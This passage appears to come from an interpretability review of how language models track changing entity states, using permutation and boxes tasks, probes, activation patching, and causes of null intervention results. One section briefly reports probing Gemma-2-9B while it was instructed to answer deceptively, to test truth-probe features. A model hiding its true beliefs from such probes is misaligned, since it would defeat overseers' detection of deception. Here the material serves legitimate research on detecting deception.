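| 2 | 3 tokens | all 8 | 4 tokens |
| 3 | 4 tokens | all 8 | all 8 |

The algorithms also differ in how quickly a probe for the current order should improve with depth. With the associative algorithm, each token can combine information from up to 2ˡ permutations after layer l, so the share of states that a probe can decode should double with each layer. Seven layers are therefore enough for 100 permutations.

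Li and colleagues found the associative pattern in many of their models, in both the patching and the probing results. The other models showed a variant that starts with a shortcut, which is to compute the permutation's *parity* in early layers, apparently by attending to the odd permutations. Any permutation is equivalent to a series of two-object swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible final orders, and these models worked out the rest associatively. Patching a middle layer in such a model can restore everything about the final order except its parity.

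Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and initial weights, and sometimes on the order of the training data alone. The purely associative models generally did better on long sequences. No model showed the sequential or the fully parallel pattern. Li and colleagues note that matching an algorithm's pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it, and the actual computations are probably messier.

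In these models, an intermediate token combines several updates into a state, and later tokens use some, but not all, of these results. In the ideal associative algorithm, the eighth token gets the order after four permutations from the fourth token and combines it with the joint effect of permutations five to eight. It doesn't use the order at the seventh token, because that order is complete only in layer 3, which is too late. A probe would find that order at the seventh token, and the model's answer there depends on it, but overwriting it would not affect the answer at the eighth. So even in a model that keeps its state up to date, the most recent stored state can be irrelevant to the next answer.

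### Arithmetic at the last token

The opposite extreme comes from sums such as 42 + 20 − 15. A model could work out 42 + 20 at the token "20", store the result, and subtract 15 later. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether Llama-3-8B needs to do anything like this. They restricted the model in three steps:

1. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, no token received information about the other numbers. They replaced each token's vector with its average over many sums that have the same token in that place but random numbers elsewhere.
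2. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend to other tokens (apart from the marker that starts the text, which every token could always see).
3. In the remaining layers, the last token had to finish alone.

On sums of the form A + B + C, the restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. Performance collapsed when the information was held back for one more layer. The token for B never had access to A, so the restricted model can't have stored A + B there.

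Attention patterns suggest that the last token collects A, B and C separately in the full model. Three of the most important heads at that token each attend to a different number, and they do much the same in the full model. The shortcut's sufficiency would not show this on its own, because the full model might also compute A + B early.

The results for sums in words are more relevant to entity tracking. On phrases like "The sum of A and B is", the restricted model did as well as the full one. In a story problem, John has A cookies, gives Jane B cookies, and the model must work out how many he has left. The full model answered 99.4% of these correctly, but the restricted model kept only 2% of those correct answers. For a short Python program that adds two variables, it kept 0.1%.

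So when a number belongs to somebody or something, the model needs tokens to exchange information before the last token collects it. It is unclear what they exchange. "B cookies" could hold John's new total, as in an eager model, or the early layers might only link each number to its owner, which a lazy model also needs. Mamidanna and colleagues also reused the restrictions they had found for A + B + C without adjusting them, so part of the failure may arise because stories need a different division of the layers.

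### Why the results differ

Training probably explains a good deal about when a model works out a changed state. Li and colleagues trained their models to give the current state after *every* permutation, so each token is an answer position and the state has to be available there. In ordinary text, the next word after "Swap the items of R and S." hardly ever depends on what R now contains. Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that constant pressure to predict the next token leaves models little capacity to prepare results they might need later.

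Results from Gemma 2 give some support for this. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict words up to five tokens ahead from a single vector. Features that the model had learned to help with later tokens contributed less to these predictions than features that help with the next token. This fits what *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* calls the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which says that the features that help most with the current prediction also help with later predictions. The contents of a box after a swap would usually not be among those features. But predicting words a few tokens ahead is very different from answering a question about a box, so this evidence is indirect at best.

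Training for an answer at every token can't be the only way to get eager computation. Wu and colleagues trained a network on chains of variables, and it computes the value of q at the line "q = b", although the next line rarely uses it. The network was slow to become reliable at this, with accuracy rising from 56% to 99% only between about 34,000 and 105,000 training steps. Before that, cruder methods had been enough for about half the programs. Every program it saw also ended with a question about a variable, so intermediate values mattered far more often than in ordinary text.

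Tang and colleagues prefer the explanation that objects in the boxes task have names, so a model can locate an object from its latest mention alone. This shortcut doesn't work for permutations, because the effect of each one depends on the order that the previous ones produced.

This can't be the whole explanation either, since Oh and Demberg's swap doesn't name an object and the models still seem to handle it lazily. But a single swap is easy to work out after the question. If the text swaps R with S, then S with T, then T with R, a lazy model has to work through all three swaps after reading the question, and each depends on the one before. Combining updates in advance would help most in such cases. The extra swap in Oh and Demberg's five-box prompts was only a distractor, and they list multiple swaps as future work. So far, the evidence for lazy updating comes from cases that leave little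 to work out after the question.

A model that can write before it answers can also record the state in its text. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write the state after each update. The late layers at the last token then only have to produce the next state, because the earlier ones are already in the text.

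The position of the question may also matter. In the boxes task and the swap task, the question comes last, so a model that updated the state at each operation would have to maintain the contents of every box, most of which nobody will ask about. Tang and colleagues suggest that this discourages tracking, because models tend to compute only what is relevant to their goal. The permutation task always asks for the complete order, so the model needs the whole state. One could test this explanation by putting the question first, so that the model would have to keep only the relevant box up to date as it read the operations. If patching the update tokens transferred the new contents in these prompts but not in the usual ones, the position of the question would explain much of the difference between the tasks.

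## Which decodable states does the model ignore?

The swap experiments found no finished record of the boxes at the update tokens, but probes find other signals there, and interventions suggest that models use some of them and ignore others. Two cases are detailed enough to compare. In one, a model marks a removed object at two tokens, but only one of the marks seems to affect the answer. In the other, the tokens that describe one person also encode a trait of the person described just before, and the model uses this information for some questions but not others.

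### The tag on a removed object

Suppose Box 2 holds the clock and the jar, and the text then says "Remove the jar from Box 2". To say what Box 2 contains, a model has to name the clock and leave out the jar, although the word "jar" now occurs twice in the text. Tang and colleagues first measured how such a phrase changes the removed object's logit, compared with a similar prompt without the removal. They used 500 prompts with a removal from the box the question asks about and 500 with a removal from another box.

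In CodeLlama-13B, the jar's logit hardly changed on average, while the logits of the other objects rose. The extra phrase seems to make every object in the text a more likely answer, but this effect is much weaker for the jar, so the jar drops in the ranking.

An object removed from a box other than the queried one also fell behind the others, though by less. This would not be expected from a model that kept removals separate for each box, because that object was never in the queried box. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that Tang and colleagues tested showed the same pattern.

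To find the signal responsible, they trained 700 probes for each layer, one for each pairing of a box and an object. Each probe predicted one of three labels: the object was never in the box, is there now, or has been taken away. They trained one set of probes at the objects' names and another at the box numbers, using every phrase in the description and the operations. Most of the 700 pairs never occur in a given story, so the useful score covers only the pair in the current phrase, such as the jar and Box 2.

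By this score, both tokens carry the tag, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. Probes do better at the box number than at the object's name only because of the move operations. In "Move the apple in Box 1 to Box 3", the apple leaves one box and enters another, but neither box number has appeared by the word "apple", so a probe there has to guess which is which. Moves make up a third of the operations, and guessing gets half of them wrong. Tang and colleagues estimate that this limits the probes at the object's name to an accuracy of about 84%, which is roughly what those probes reached in Llama-3.1-70B. Without the moves, the probes at the name are almost perfect in CodeLlama-13B, and those at the box number do considerably worse.

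In long prompts, the probes' accuracy at the box number falls steadily as the phrase appears later, while their accuracy at the name stays about the same.

### Erasing the tag

Tang and colleagues ran the causal test on 100 prompts per operation, all of which the model had answered correctly. They projected out the probes' directions at the name or the box number, one layer at a time, and let the model write its answer. For a removal, the erasure succeeded only if the jar reappeared in the answer and the clock stayed. For a "Put" operation, they erased the tag that marks the new object as being in the box. This erasure succeeded only if the new object disappeared from the answer and the box's original contents stayed.

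| Operation | Tag erased at the object's name | Tag erased at the box number |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the jar | The jar comes back (early layers) | The jar stays out |
| Put in the watch | The watch disappears, but the original contents often do too | The watch disappears and the original contents stay (a few early layers) |

Moves behaved like a combination of the two. The tag for the object leaving a box mattered at the object's name, and the tag for its arrival in the new box mattered at the number. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

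The failure with removals is more informative because the same kind of erasure, at the same kind of token, does change the answer when the operation is "Put", which adds an object. This shows that the method can work at such tokens and that later tokens can access the box number in at least some cases. The "Put" result also fits the earlier finding that attention heads at the number in the question attend to previous mentions of that number to retrieve the box's contents.

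In about 80% of the errors on "Put" after erasure at the name, the model named an object next to the right one in the list. In another 10% or so, it listed objects in the order of the text, usually from the beginning. The model mostly still gave the same number of objects as before the erasure, which suggests that it tracks the number of objects separately from their identities.

Tang and colleagues tried several other edits at the box number to bring the jar back. They erased the tag across several layers at once, pushed the vector to the other side of the probe's boundary, and strengthened the signal that the jar was present, but none of these edits worked.

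These attempts leave open the possibility that the tag at "jar" and the tag at "2" are each enough to keep the jar out of the answer. "Jar" comes before "2" in the phrase, so the tag at "2" may partly derive from the tag at "jar". Erasing the tag at "jar" in an early layer might then stop the tag at "2" from forming, whereas erasing the tag at "2" leaves the one at "jar" intact. The results would therefore look the same if either tag were enough. Erasure shows that the model doesn't need the tag at "2", but not that it never reads it. A stricter test would erase the tag at "jar" while holding the vector at "2" at its original values. If the jar still appeared in the answer, the tag at "2" would not be enough by itself to suppress it.

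### Why removal becomes global

In these prompts, the object always comes before the box number. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so at "jar" the model has processed "Remove the jar" but not "from Box 2". The tag at "jar" can therefore encode that the jar is being removed, but not from which box. Only the tag at the number can encode both. A model that uses only the tag at "jar" will treat the jar as removed from every box.

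The original boxes task can't reveal this, because no object is ever in two boxes at once. If someone removes the jar from Box 2, it really is gone from everywhere. The misleading stories mentioned earlier do reveal it, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer there. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations:

- **Wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
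- **Two of the same object.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text says to remove the pill from Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
- **Put back.** The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then put it in Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

In all three, the object should be in the answer. The table gives the share of prompts where the model left it out, and the share of those failures where erasing the tag at the object's name, at the best single layer, brought the object back.

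| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: left out | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two of the same object | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The wrong-box prompts give the highest failure rates, but they are also the least fair test. Someone who reads "remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might reasonably think the writer got the box number wrong and wanted the hat removed. The prompts with two pills are better evidence because the instruction makes sense as written. CodeLlama-13B still left out the remaining pill more than half the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so about a quarter of the time.

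The prediction failed for Llama-3.1-70B when the text put the object back. A tag that simply suppressed the peach would keep it out of the answer here too, but the model left it out only 1% of the time. It must have some way to let a later "Put" override an earlier removal. The 50% repair rate in that row comes from about three prompts, so it means very little. CodeLlama-13B usually failed on these prompts, and erasing the tag seldom helped. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model also has to work out which operation came last, and erasure can't fix that.

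Even in CodeLlama-13B, removal isn't completely global. The model kept the second pill in 44% of cases, and a removal from the box in question lowered an object's rank more than a removal from another box did. So the model probably has a mechanism that takes the box into account, but it is too weak to prevent many of these mistakes. Tang and colleagues have not found the heads that carry the tag's effect to the answer.

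These failures also help address the gap in the erasure test. In a wrong-box prompt, any tag at the number concerns Box 0, but the question is about Box 3. If removal required the number's tag to match the box in the question, the model would keep the hat. Instead, it usually drops the hat, and erasing the tag at "hat" usually restores it. The number's tag therefore doesn't reliably limit the removal to the right box, the only function it could serve that the name's tag can't.

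Oddly, the model relies on the less informative of the two tags. Part of the reason may be that the other tag declines over long prompts, which makes the tag at the name more dependable when there are many operations. In a separate experiment at layer 3, erasing the name's tag worked about equally well wherever the removal came in the prompt. But the other tag may also weaken because nothing trained the model to maintain it, so its decline could as easily be a result of the preference as a cause. Tang and colleagues do not settle where the preference comes from.

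### A second person at the same token

The other case comes from experiments in 2026, mainly with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, that used lists of people such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The tokens about Bob can take in information from the tokens about Alice, so the researchers wanted to know whether one token's vector can encode both people's traits.

For the probes, the researchers used longer texts, each with eight people. Several sentences illustrated each person's trait, for example by describing someone who replays conversations hours after they end. They took the vector at each of the four full stops in a description and tried to decode from it the traits of everyone described so far.

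An ordinary probe isn't suited to this. It gives one prediction for each vector, so at a full stop about Bob it would have to give the same answer for Alice's trait as for Bob's. A *multi-slot probe* has several sets of weights, called slots, and learns which slot to use for which person. In outline, the probability it gives to trait z for person e, from the vector h at token t, is

p(z | h, t, e) = Σₖ r(k | t, e) · softmax(Aₖh + bₖ)

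Each slot k is a linear probe with its own directions Aₖ, shared across all tokens and people. The routing probabilities r(k | t, e) sum to 1 and weight the slots. If the model encodes "the current person is tall" and "the previous person is tall" along different directions, the probe can learn a slot for each, and use the first when e is the person being described and the second when e is the previous person. With a single slot, this is an ordinary linear probe.

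| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second slot. One slot decodes the current person (the *current-entity slot*) and another decodes the previous person (the *prior-entity slot*). The rest mostly decode people further back, especially the first person in the list. Going from four slots to seven adds only about 2 points for Qwen3-32B.

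The 56% accuracy is an average that includes people described much earlier. With eight people and four full stops each, there are 144 combinations of a full stop and a person described so far. The current person accounts for 32 of them (22%) and the previous person for 28 (19%). If every combination counts equally, decoding the previous person perfectly could add at most 19 points to the average, and the second slot adds 17.3. This is consistent with a probe that gets the previous person right nearly every time and does poorly on most of the others.

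The multi-slot probe might have imposed this structure on the data, so the researchers also trained a separate ordinary probe for each full stop and each person. These probes were less accurate overall, at 50.3%, but the pattern was much the same. Accuracy was good for the current person, fairly good for the previous one, and fell rapidly for people before that.

The directions of the two main slots are nearly perpendicular, so a single vector can encode, with little interference, both that Bob is cool and that the previous person was tall.

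### Which questions use the prior-entity slot

The researchers then tested four kinds of question, using 200 prompts for each. Each list had one three-word sentence for each of six people. In the example used here, the people are, in order, Zed, Alice (tall), Bob (cool), Carol (funny), David and Elaine. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply so that its next word would be the answer.

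**Who came after Alice?** The answer in this list is Bob. In the source prompt, Alice and Carol had changed places, so the answer was David. The researchers copied the source activations for all four tokens of Bob's and David's sentences, at every layer. Each sentence has the same words in both prompts, but the prior-entity slot should differ. After the copy, it should encode Carol as the previous person at Bob's tokens and Alice at David's tokens.

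The patch shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David. Copying only the keys had more effect than copying only the values. The model therefore seems to search for a token whose prior-entity slot contains "Alice" and then retrieve the current person's name from that token.

**Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits?** Here the researchers used steering. If they had copied Bob's tokens from a prompt in which Alice was uncool, the copied vectors might already have contained the conclusion that the two conflict. Instead, they ran the model on 1,000 random lists and computed the average vector at a trait token whenever the previous person had trait x:

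v_prior(x) = average of h, given that the previous person has trait x

In a list where Alice is tall and Bob is cool, they added the following to the vector at "cool":

0.1 × [v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall)]

This removes "the previous person is tall" and adds "the previous person is uncool", so the slots for Alice and Bob now conflict. The researchers used a factor of only 0.1, but they steered at every layer, and in trials with stronger steering the model could no longer report Bob's own trait.

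The steering made "yes" more likely, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely. This happened only when the researchers changed the input to the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Changing the keys and values of the same token did not make the model report a conflict. So the feed-forward layers at "cool" apparently compare the two slots, and later tokens seem to read the result rather than retrieving Alice's trait from Bob's tokens and doing the comparison themselves.

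**Is anyone in the list tall?** In the base prompt, Alice was funny and nobody was tall. In the source prompt, Alice was tall. Copying the tokens of Alice's sentence made the model favour "yes", but copying the tokens of Bob's sentence, where the prior-entity slot should now encode "tall", had almost no effect.

The researchers asked the model, "What is the tall one's name?" The base prompt made Alice tall and Carol funny, and the source prompt swapped their traits. Copying Alice's and Carol's own sentences moved the answer towards Carol. Copying the sentence after each, Bob's and David's, again had no effect. The researchers also mention that steering along the prior-entity directions had no effect when they asked the model to recite the whole list.

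| Question | Does changing the prior-entity slot affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes, mainly through the keys |
| Do neighbours have opposite traits? | Yes, through the feed-forward layers at the same token |
| Is anyone tall? | No |
| What is the tall one's name? | No |

In the two successful cases, no later token reads the previous person's *trait* from the prior-entity slot. To answer who came after Alice, the model uses that slot to find a token, then reads the answer from the token's current-entity slot. To detect a conflict, it uses the trait without moving it to another token. Both questions the model failed would require a later token to search for "tall" in the prior-entity slot, and the last one would also require it to retrieve Alice's name from there.

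### How far the four tests go

The probes decoded traits at the full stops of long descriptions, while the patches changed three-word sentences. The slot probably exists in short lists too, since changing it there had the predicted effects in the first two tests. But the first test concerns the previous person's name, and in the second the researchers inserted the trait themselves. Neither measures how well a probe can decode "tall" at Bob's tokens in a short list, or whether a patch copies that information strongly enough to matter. Running the multi-slot probe on the lists from the last two tests would provide the missing measurements.

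The other difficulty is that Alice's tokens stayed in place whenever the researchers patched Bob's. This matters most for the question about the tall one's name. After the patch, David's tokens should encode that the previous person, Carol, was tall, but Alice's tokens still encode that Alice is tall. If the model answers "Alice", it may be relying on a direct description over an indirect one, and it might still use the slot if that were the only source.

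Asking whether anyone is tall is less open to this objection. Alice's tokens indicate that she is funny, which doesn't contradict "tall" appearing elsewhere in the list. A model that searched both slots would find "tall" at Bob's tokens and should lean at least slightly towards "yes". The model showed no such lean, which is the best evidence that it doesn't use the slot to answer this kind of question. But each test used only one way of asking and supplied the start of the reply, so the results provide little evidence about a model that can reason at length first.

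### Two bindings on one token

If models can't retrieve a previous person's trait from a token that is mainly about someone else, they should have trouble with sentences in which one word completes two facts. The same researchers tested this with 100 passages like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." In the first sentence, "food" completes both "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes". For each passage, the model had to complete four statements such as "Alice is the one who prepares", where the right word is "food".

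Guessing between "food" and "drinks" gives 50% accuracy. A model that stored only one of the two facts at each noun would answer half the questions correctly and guess on the rest, scoring 75% overall. Accuracy up to 75% is therefore no evidence that a model can store both facts.

Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing. Much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, were the most reliable. Within each family, the more capable model did better.

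Two controls suggest that the shared noun causes the difficulty. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the noun comes first, so a model can store "food, prepared" at "Alice" and "food, consumed" at "Bob".

The researchers could test only the best models' answers, so it is unknown how those models succeed. A model might compress each pair, such as "Alice prepares", into a single direction and put both directions on the noun. It might use slots that later tokens can search. Or it might put one of the facts on the next token, such as the full stop. In that case, a good score wouldn't show that the model can retrieve two bindings from one token.

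The link to the prior-entity slot is also indirect. In the slot experiments, the person's description is complete at that person's own tokens. In these sentences, the object of "Alice prepares" comes only after Bob is mentioned, so the model has no earlier token with Alice's complete description to use. The failures fit the idea that a later token can look up only one entity at each position, but a model might also fail because it misparses the sentence.

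### A better source or an unreadable format

The results for removal suggest that the model doesn't use the tag at the box number because it has another source for the same information. The name's tag also encodes that the jar is gone, and it comes earlier and is more reliable in a long prompt. In most stories, a model that uses the name's tag gains nothing by also using the number's tag.

Competition of this kind can be strong enough to produce a wrong answer. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that assigned several values in turn to the same variable, and the model sometimes answered with an old value. They took 120 of these failures and made matching prompts that the model answered correctly, by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments so that its old values no longer competed. Copying the old values' keys from the successful runs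 into the failed ones closed 49% of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, while copying the current value's keys widened it. So competition from the old values caused at least part of the problem, and the model could make more use of the current value when that competition was weaker.

A rival source can also influence the model without determining its output. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied dialogues in which a user asks for something and may later change the request, say from a table on Tuesday to one on Thursday. In eight models, they blocked later tokens from attending to the first mention of "Tuesday". This lowered the models' preference for Tuesday by an average of 14.7 units of log-probability if the user still wanted Tuesday, and by 6.3 if the user had since changed to Thursday. Some drop is expected in both cases, because the model loses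 its only mention of the word. But the drop of 6.3 means that the outdated mention still had an effect, even though the models relied on it much less.

The model seems to ignore the prior-entity slot because of its format. Suppose an attention head at a later token uses a query q to find "tall". If u and w are the directions for "the current person is tall" and "the previous person is tall", and W is the matrix that turns vectors into keys, the match is roughly q·Wu at Alice's tokens and q·Ww at Bob's. Because u and w are nearly perpendicular, a query can give a high score to one and almost none to the other. (This isn't guaranteed, since W could map both to similar keys.) A head that looks for the current person's trait would then give little attention to Bob's tokens, although a probe with its own weights for w can easily read "tall" there.

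This is an advantage for most questions. If "tall" had the same format at Bob's tokens as at Alice's, a search for the tall person would find both of them, and the model might well answer "Bob". With a separate format, Alice's trait is available at Bob's tokens for comparisons but isn't mistaken for his.

This also means that the token alone can't determine whether the model ignores a state. At the box number, the model uses a tag showing that an object has arrived but seems not to need the tag showing that an object has gone. Bob's tokens carry information about Alice that the model uses for some questions but not others.

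The two explanations are hard to separate because each could also apply to the other case. Alice's own tokens are a competing source for her trait, and the model generally seems to rely more on the original mention of a fact, as Oh and Demberg found when the sock's identity came directly from the opening description. The tag at the box number may have a format that no attention head uses to determine what to leave out.

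Removing the preferred source would help decide between these explanations. For the list, one could replace Alice's tokens with those from a prompt in which she is funny, and leave Bob's tokens as they were when she was tall. If the model's answer was then that someone in the list was tall, that would show it can read the prior-entity slot and had merely relied on Alice's tokens before. If the answer was still no, the format would be the more likely reason. For the box, the corresponding test is to erase the tag at "jar", keep the one at "2", and see whether the jar stays out of the answer.

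## When does a failed intervention show that a state is unused?

Both examples of ignored states depend on interventions that had no effect. When Tang and colleagues erased the remove tag at the box number, the model still left the jar out of its answer. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) changed the prior-entity slot, and the model's answers about who was tall stayed the same. A model that ignored the state would produce these results, but an intervention can also fail when the model uses the state.

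The simplest reason an intervention fails is that the patch changed nothing. Suppose the base prompt contains "Box R contains the rabbit" and the source prompt contains "Box R contains the egg". The two prompts are identical up to and including "R", so their vectors at "R" are identical too, and copying one over the other has no effect. The model may still use the vector at "R". *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that an entity's token can't encode a value that comes later, but it can still carry an address that the model uses to find that value.

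### The model had already read the state

If later tokens read "the jar is gone" from the word "jar" at layer 8, erasing that information at layer 20 is too late to affect the reading, and so is patching it there. A null result at one layer is therefore no evidence about whether later tokens read the state at lower layers.

In Hochman and colleagues' factual recall experiments, the entity's vector needed no further processing after, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Later tokens still used the vector above that point, since replacing it there with one for a different entity broke the answer in more than 99% of cases.

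The reverse experiment kept the right entity above that point and put a different one below it. LLaMA still failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. In about half of the cases, the model also needed something from the lower layers, so an intervention at a single layer can miss part of what later tokens read.

### Another token has the same information

Suppose an eager model records "R: sock" at both the letter "R" and the full stop of the swap sentence, and either record is enough to produce the answer. Erasing one leaves the other, so each erasure gives a null result when done alone. Erasing both changes the answer. The difference between the joint effect and the separate ones is the *interaction*:

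interaction = effect(both) − effect(first) − effect(second)

If the model uses neither record, intervening on one or both has no effect. If either record is enough on its own, intervening on just one has no effect, but intervening on both has a large effect.

Matching copies can also hide an effect, as the two copies of a character's marker did in the stories Prakash and colleagues used.

Models don't always make such copies. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment that blocked attention to an entity's name but left the surrounding tokens available. The models mostly produced a wrong name or something that wasn't a name. The surrounding tokens generally did not store the name, although their attention to it had helped the models copy it. The prompts followed a few short templates, so the result may not carry over to boxes.

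Redundancy can also occur within a single token. Hochman and colleagues looked for a second set of layers that could work out the same fact at the entity's own position, and found one in 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen. The second set finished much later, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the models use these layers in ordinary runs. But if later layers can redo the work of earlier ones, the effect of an early intervention may not last.

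### The state survived the erasure

Suppose an experimenter erases "the jar is gone" from the "2" in "Remove the jar from Box 2" at layer 8. At layer 9, the "2" can attend to "jar" and recover that information. If later tokens then read it from the "2" at layer 12, the erasure doesn't affect them, even though they use the state.

Erasure may also leave part of the state in place, because it removes only the directions that a probe relies on. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that such methods can leave some of a concept behind and damage other features, because a probe may rely partly on features that merely correlate with the concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* cites Canby and colleagues (2025) for the requirements that an intervention be *complete*, changing all of the targeted information, and *selective*,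 leaving unrelated information alone.

Removing more directions makes erasure more complete but also does more general damage, as Elazar and colleagues found when they removed random directions from BERT. For a null result, completeness is the greater concern, because damage to unrelated information usually produces false effects rather than false nulls. One way to check for incomplete erasure is to train a new probe on the vectors after the erasure, at the same layer and at the layers above. If the probe can still decode that the jar is gone, the null result is weak evidence that the state is unused.

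### Later components made up for the loss

Suppose one attention head normally supplies "sock" at the answer position. If an intervention disables that head, another head that usually contributes little might supply "sock" instead. Interpretability researchers call this *self-repair*, and McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023.

The best-documented case of other heads compensating for removed ones is in GPT-2 small, when it completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects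 would suggest.

An experimenter can't always identify such backups in advance. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head when each head is measured only in the intact model. They instead ranked heads by how much the effect of removing each one grew after the three main heads were removed. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads, not to damage in general.

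Researchers disagree about what causes self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. In their account, some components are *counterweights*, which push against another component's signal even in the undamaged model. Removing the signal also removes the push against it, so the output changes less than expected.

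To test this, they varied the strength λ of a signal. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at 0 it is neutral, and at −1 it has the value from a prompt with the opposite answer. A later component's contribution to the answer then follows nearly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

For a counterweight, γ is negative. A backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat at first and then rise. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 directions tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. The directions were chosen for their links to words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

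Both kinds of repair may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time increased the backup response and reduced the suppression of copying almost to zero. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the loss of that input alone does not seem to explain it.

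These experiments removed heads and neurons, not an entity's state at a token. If a state is erased, a backup head can still supply "sock" only if the information is available from another source, but a counterweight can explain a null result without one. Suppose the tag at "jar" lowers the logit of "jar" by 4, and a counterweight responds by raising it by 3. Erasing the tag removes both effects, so the logit rises by only 1. That may be too little to make the model include the jar in its answer, but the experimenter would see the change by measuring the logit.

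### The probe found the wrong direction

A probe at the token "2" might detect the jar's removal from traces of the words "Remove" and "jar", while the model uses a separate direction that encodes the removal itself. Erasing the probe's direction would then leave the model's answer unchanged.

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines such a mismatch in Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks an activation down into a few active *features* from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the weights of a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, though about 2 would be expected by chance. They then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

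| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by probe weight and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction had a clear effect, so the direction was at least partly right. But picking out the important features from the probe's weights alone would have been a mistake. The 16 features closest to those weights made up more than twice as much of the vector as the 16 that were high on both lists, but removing them changed only half as many answers.

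A larger intervention can have a smaller effect. Removing 96 of the features that the two rankings shared changed 31% of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the other 30 pushed the answers the other way. An experimenter who tried only the largest set would have underestimated how much the model depends on these features.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a more complete mismatch between decoding and intervention results in a small puzzle-solving network that isn't a language model. The network repeatedly revises a high-level and a low-level internal state over 16 steps. On Sudoku, linear probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a digit broke a rule. Removing a probe's direction had about as little effect as removing a random one. But setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct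 cells by 19.3 percentage points.

So the network depends on this state, but not on the particular directions the probes found. It may still use information about broken rules, which could be spread over many of each state's 512 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder didn't locate this information either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy on Sudoku by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features.

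### The intervention was too weak

A patch can move the logits towards "rabbit" while the model still answers "sock", so an experimenter who looks only at the answer may miss an effect that the recovery score would show.

The result also depends on the type of intervention. On mazes, setting the puzzle network's low-level state to zero at a single step lowered the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points. Replacing it with the state from a different maze lowered the share by 43 to 56 points. The network can probably recover from missing information more easily than from wrong information.

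The choice of measure can also hide an effect. Setting the high-level state to zero at every step cut the share of valid paths by 32.5 points but changed the accuracy on individual maze squares by only 0.8 points, because most squares are walls or open spaces that never change.

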